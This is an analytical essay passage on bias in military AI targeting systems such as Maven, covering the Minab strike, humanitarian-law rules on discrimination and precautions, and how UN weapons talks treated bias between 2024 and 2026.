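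Those accounts mostly describe a failure to update a file. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note went unread and the military's computer systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new images.

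Nothing in these reports suggests that Maven misjudged one group of people more often than another, so Minab is not evidence of algorithmic bias. The clearest fault is outdated data, which could have misled a person working without AI too. Automation bias is harder to rule out. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude model, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. At that pace, people have little time to compare images of each site and may assume that the system has already done so.

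Commanders chose that pace, however. Lawfare argues that the problem is the Defense Department's policy, not the presence of AI in targeting. That seems the best reading of the public evidence, but AI still mattered because the software made the pace possible. The Minab strike therefore supports Bode's view that these failures are socio-technical better than it supports her more specific worry about biased algorithms. A thorough review could show how much policy and software each contributed, but in July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

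### "Better than human judgement"

Mistakes like the one in Minab are also an argument for better machines, since a program could compare old and new satellite images of every target without tiring. Bode responds to the general claim that AI may be "better than human judgement" by arguing that an army can't replace human judgement with a system that human judgements have shaped throughout.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued the opposite. A machine feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it might obey the laws of war where soldiers panic or take revenge. Kahn and colleagues describe an incident that supports him, in which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification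 and substituted their own.

Bode's reply rebuts the claim that AI takes human prejudice out of war, but it does not refute Arkin. He can agree that people shaped every part of the system and add that they did so calmly, with time for colleagues to check their work. But staying calm doesn't remove the bias she describes. An analyst who labels every young man in a district as a suspect may be perfectly calm, and a system trained on those labels will reproduce them. Fear and prejudice are different sources of error, and only measurement can show which kills more civilians.

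The available figures are not much help. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. AI has improved a great deal since then. The comparison doesn't test Arkin's argument, because the analysts were presumably not under fire, or Bode's, because there are no separate results for different groups of people.

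A better study would give the same cases to people alone, to the software alone and to people advised by the software, then report the errors for each group of civilians. It would also have to report more than averages, because a biased system repeats the same bias in every unit that uses it, while a prejudiced officer affects only his or her own decisions. That is probably the strongest reason to hold software to a higher standard than any individual soldier. It is also a reason to test the software before a war, since engineers can run one program through thousands of cases but can't do the same with thousands of officers.

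## What bias means under the laws of war and in the weapons talks

Tests before a war may show an army that its software misjudges one group more often than another. International humanitarian law (IHL) has no rule about error rates, so whether the army may still use the software depends on rules that states wrote with human soldiers in mind. Bode and Bhila argue that the rules against discrimination already apply to such software.

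### The rules against adverse distinction

Their argument has four steps.

1. IHL forbids adverse distinction on grounds such as race, sex or religion.
2. Algorithmic bias typically consists of such distinctions.
3. Bias is rooted in social institutions, so it often arises without anybody intending it.
4. Biased practices can therefore be unlawful even if nobody intended them.

For the first step they cite two rules, which differ more than their argument suggests. Rule 88 of the ICRC's study of customary law (rules that states follow because they regard them as binding) prohibits adverse distinction "in the application of international humanitarian law" and does not mention intent. Article 85(4)(c) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, is much narrower. It makes apartheid and other degrading practices based on racial discrimination grave breaches, the most serious kind of violation, but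 only "when committed wilfully". An accidental skew in a classifier is not wilful, so this article counts against the claim that intent is unnecessary.

Rule 88 supports them better, but it forbids distinctions *based on* race, sex and the other grounds. A system that uses sex as an input draws such a distinction. A system that makes more mistakes about dark-skinned people because its cameras work poorly in low light does not obviously do so, although those people are just as badly off. Human rights law often treats unequal effects as indirect discrimination, and Bode and Bhila would need to show that IHL does the same. Instead they argue from the fact that bias is systemic, but the source of bias doesn't settle what the law requires.

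The ICRC's study places Rule 88 among the guarantees for people in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners. Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers, write in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that the prohibition is well established for such people but less clearly applies to targeting, though some commentators think it does. Someone on a drone's camera is not normally in the attacker's power. The case for applying the rule is therefore stronger for software that helps soldiers decide whom to detain than for software that picks targets.

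An unequal error rate is probably not a violation of the targeting rules by itself. In the invented example, the system wrongly flagged 1% of civilians in group A and 4% in group B. Attacking everyone flagged in group A would be unlawful even though the software favours that group, because more than a third of the people flagged are civilians. If soldiers used the flags only to decide where to look more closely, and caught every mistake, the disparity would not lead to any unlawful attacks.

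The disparity still matters because a commander who knows that fewer than a third of the flags in group B are right should be less willing to trust them without checking.

### Civilians mistaken for threats and civilians missed

Bruun and Bo base their own legal argument mainly on this duty to check. They describe two ways bias can lead to unlawful harm.

In the first, the system misidentifies civilians as threats. For example, its developers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, even though migrant workers also use them. They might also train it to classify any group of armed men as a target, even though the men could be hunting or celebrating. The danger is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because the system then has to rely on assumptions about how they behave. The system can also misidentify buildings. Software that looks for temporary command posts may classify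 a peaceful religious gathering as enemy activity.

In the second, the system fails to notice civilians at all. Bruun and Bo give the example of people in wheelchairs, whom a detector may miss if few of them appear in its training data. Suppose that a detector finds 90% of people who resemble those in its training data and 40% of everyone else. In a village of 40 people, 30 of whom resemble the training data, it would find 31, or about 78%. In another village of 40, where nobody resembles the training data, it would find only 16. A commander who assumed that the detector had again found 78% of the people would estimate that 21 lived there, about half the true number.

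The proportionality rule may not cover this mistake, because it compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the military advantage. A commander who honestly expected 21 people to be there has not obviously broken it. The rule on precautions covers what the attacker should have done to learn the facts, which is probably why Bruun and Bo emphasize it most. They say the duty to take constant care to spare civilians arguably requires attention to differences in gender, age, ethnicity and disability. If they are right, the law requires measures against bias.

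The duty to take precautions is a better foundation than adverse distinction, since it clearly applies to attacks and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But it requires only what is feasible, so a state might argue that it had no data on a particular minority. That excuse gets weaker as evidence of bias accumulates, though Bruun and Bo warn that collecting the missing data may mean more surveillance of the local population.

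For decision-support systems, they recommend several layers of human checking. An autonomous weapon's choices may be impossible to check once it is active, so they would restrict it beforehand to situations that don't depend on judging human activity or characteristics. An army that took this advice would hardly ever use such weapons against people, even if no treaty banned that use.

### Military-age men

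Sex and age are harder to dismiss than prepaid phone cards as signs that someone is a fighter, because in many wars nearly all the fighters are men between about 18 and 45. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 2,000 men of that age, and 100 of them are the town's only fighters. Suppose also that 80% of the fighters and 10% of the civilian men of that age carry rifles.

| What the army knows about a person | Fighters who fit | Civilians who fit | Chance that the person is a fighter |
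|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Is also a man of military age | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Also carries a rifle | 80 | 190 | 30% |

Sex and age make it five times as likely that someone is a fighter, so they are evidence. But 95% of the men are civilians, and so are 70% of those with rifles. The law doesn't treat sex or age as a test of status. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and an attacker who is in doubt must presume a person is a civilian.

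Giving sex and age more weight than the facts support is bias. This can happen if analysts label dead men as fighters because they were men, or if developers apply a pattern from one war to another where it doesn't hold. It also happens when an army stops looking for better evidence. Once soldiers see someone firing at them, that person's sex and age add no useful evidence.

The same assumption can distort the count of bystanders. If 20 civilians are near a target and the software classes eight of them as probable fighters because they are young men, a commander will expect at most 12 civilian deaths. The eight men are also more likely to be targeted, and their deaths are less likely to be counted as civilian deaths. Palestine raised this kind of gender bias in a 2023 submission to the GGE, cited in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Rule 88 lists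 sex among its prohibited grounds, but age would have to come under "other similar criteria".

### Is "mitigation" too weak?

Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, objects to how states talk about bias. International law requires them to eliminate discrimination, but the term "bias mitigation" suggests that some discrimination is acceptable if they have tried to reduce it. The term also replaces a duty to achieve a result with a duty to show effort. On this view, a state that only had to mitigate bias could keep using a discriminatory system as long as it was less biased than before.

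Kgomosotho makes a similar complaint about "unintended engagements", a US term for force against people or things that commanders did not mean to target. Kgomosotho argues that most such engagements are really indiscriminate attacks, which the law already forbids outright. The criticism also applies to states that wanted stronger action on bias, since the ten sponsors of the 2024 working paper recommended safeguards against "unintended bias, such as on gender aspects".

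Part of this objection rests on confusing bias with discrimination. States can ban discrimination completely, but engineers usually can't give every group both equal error rates and equally reliable flags. IHL also includes duties to make an effort, such as the duty to take feasible precautions. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian truck for a military one after careful checks has still aimed at a specific target, so many lawyers would hesitate to call the attack indiscriminate.

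Kgomosotho's warning is more persuasive as a point about excuses. A state that killed civilians it should have identified might cite its mitigation programme as proof that it had met its obligations. Negotiators could prevent this by specifying that such measures supplement existing obligations rather than replace them.

### The wording from 2024 to 2026

The GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text, an evolving draft of elements for a possible instrument, at the group's second session in 2024. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains something close to the safeguard needed to meet Kgomosotho's objection. Under it, states, "in addition to their legal obligations", should take steps to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", which it takes to include skewed data sets. A separate paragraph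 uses the same wording for automation bias. The wording is slightly stronger than that of the 2023 report, which referred only to reducing bias, but it still names no group of people.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the GGE in a March 2026 statement that "algorithmic bias" would describe the problem better (*Box IV*, 2026). It also asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the measures could themselves become law.

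States debated the paragraph for the last time in open session on 3 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, they mostly discussed one qualifier. The latest draft had replaced "as much as possible" with language about what was feasible. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Belgium preferred the older wording. Norway saw no need for "feasible", since the paragraph was "an encouragement, not an obligation". The United States wanted no qualifier at all, and the Chair dropped it.

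None of those five delegations questioned the word "unintended" or asked the group to name race or gender, as several states had done in May 2023. They may have thought it too risky to reopen the paragraph, because many delegates were warning that further changes could upset the compromise. Peru counted the provisions on both kinds of bias among the draft's major achievements.

The United States also wanted the paragraph to say that the purpose of such measures was to comply with IHL. Pakistan and Ireland were open to the idea, but Switzerland replied that a "should" provision could go beyond existing law. If a system makes few enough mistakes about every group to be lawful, but still makes more about one of them, a paragraph tied to legal compliance might not cover that disparity, which is what concerns Bode.

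The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Hours earlier, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye had listed paragraphs that used "must". The list covered legal reviews of weapons but apparently not bias. Türkiye said the list was incomplete, but the list and Norway's remark together suggest that the provisions on bias still used "should" rather than "must".

Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which outsiders would need for a thorough check. Pakistan, Austria and others regretted that the draft of 3 September had also dropped a requirement that weapons be explainable. Explainability would help users discover that a system was judging people by their clothes.

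Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In its report, the group asked the convention's Review Conference in November 2026 to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. Austria wanted that conference to open negotiations on a protocol, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

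### What "unintended" and "should" leave out

The word "unintended" allows for skew that designers want, but it also excludes deliberate harmful choices. If a commander decides to treat all young men in a district as suspects, the paragraph doesn't address the resulting bias because it is intended. Other rules still protect the men, including the ban on attacking civilians. It is unclear whether bias remains unintended once an army has measured it and keeps using the system, as British police did with their lower threshold.

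"Algorithmic bias", in Bode's sense, would cover both cases because it depends on who suffers, regardless of intent. States would also find it harder to agree on, since they would have to decide which inequalities count as bias.

The choice between "should" and "must" shows what states are prepared to call law. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on the morning of 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He removed a paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling unlawful weapons because neither word was suitable.

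The December 2025 text used "should" for both legal reviews and measures against bias. By September 2026, the provision on legal reviews said "must", although the United States and Türkiye still objected to the wording, but the provision on bias still said "should". States had evidently not accepted Bruun and Bo's view that IHL already requires them to address bias. That doesn't prove the view wrong, because the GGE's consensus rule lets a few governments block stronger wording that the rest support.

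The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons includes a commitment to "minimize unintended bias", which appears to still be in place. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the department had last updated the directive in January 2023. Kgomosotho also cites a 2022 British defence policy that refers to mitigating bias. These commitments use much the same language as the GGE, so they give little guidance on what an army must do when it finds a disparity.

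### A ban on weapons that target people

Stop Killer Robots argues that no one can eliminate bias, and it supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people partly to rule out biased automated killing. The ICRC supports such a ban on wider grounds, including the danger to soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed the ban in August, together with a rule limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Earlier drafts had included that rule, but the Chair's text no longer does.

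The two proposals would do more about bias than the paragraph that mentions it, and neither relies on engineers to find every bias in advance. The ban would cover systems that judge whether a person is a fighter. The limit on objects would rule out targeting a civilian bus that had briefly carried troops, and probably the pickup trucks or meeting places that can serve as proxies for an ethnic or religious group.

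Even so, a ban would not remove all of the risk. An autonomous weapon that attacked only tanks could still fail to detect civilians nearby because they didn't resemble its training data. More importantly, the ban would not cover software that recommends human targets to a person who approves the attack, as Lavender does. States might even use such software in place of the banned weapons.

The September report's definition has the same limit, because it covers only systems that can select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this definition may be wider than it looks. It requires only that weapons and technological components operate together, so sensors and software that can feed an autonomous weapon might count as part of that weapon and need legal review.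 On that reading, states would have to review a program that drew up target lists for autonomous drones, but the definition would still exclude a program that only advised human commanders.

### Is bias still overlooked?

In March 2024, "under the radar" was a fairer description of how little people had analysed bias in military AI than of how rarely they had mentioned it, because few had explained which legal rules a biased system might break.

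Researchers have since filled much of that gap. Bode and Bhila, Bruun and Bo, and Kgomosotho have made legal arguments precise enough to dispute, and campaigners have taken up the same questions, for example in Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI*. Diplomats have made less progress. Bruun and Bo wrote in August 2025 that states had "only scratched the surface", and the debate a year later over the word "feasible" went little deeper. The UN's disarmament office lists no 2026 side events with bias in their titles (UNODA 2026), whereas there were at least two in 2024. This is weak evidence, since speakers may well have discussed bias at events with broader titles.

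Regulation has advanced least. The GGE's text now treats bias separately, which it did not do in 2019, but states have agreed only to encourage one another to address it, and only in autonomous weapons. Under the December 2025 text, states should test these weapons in realistic simulations, but it does not call for separate results for different groups of civilians. Without those results, an army could follow the testing advice and still not learn that its system was biased.
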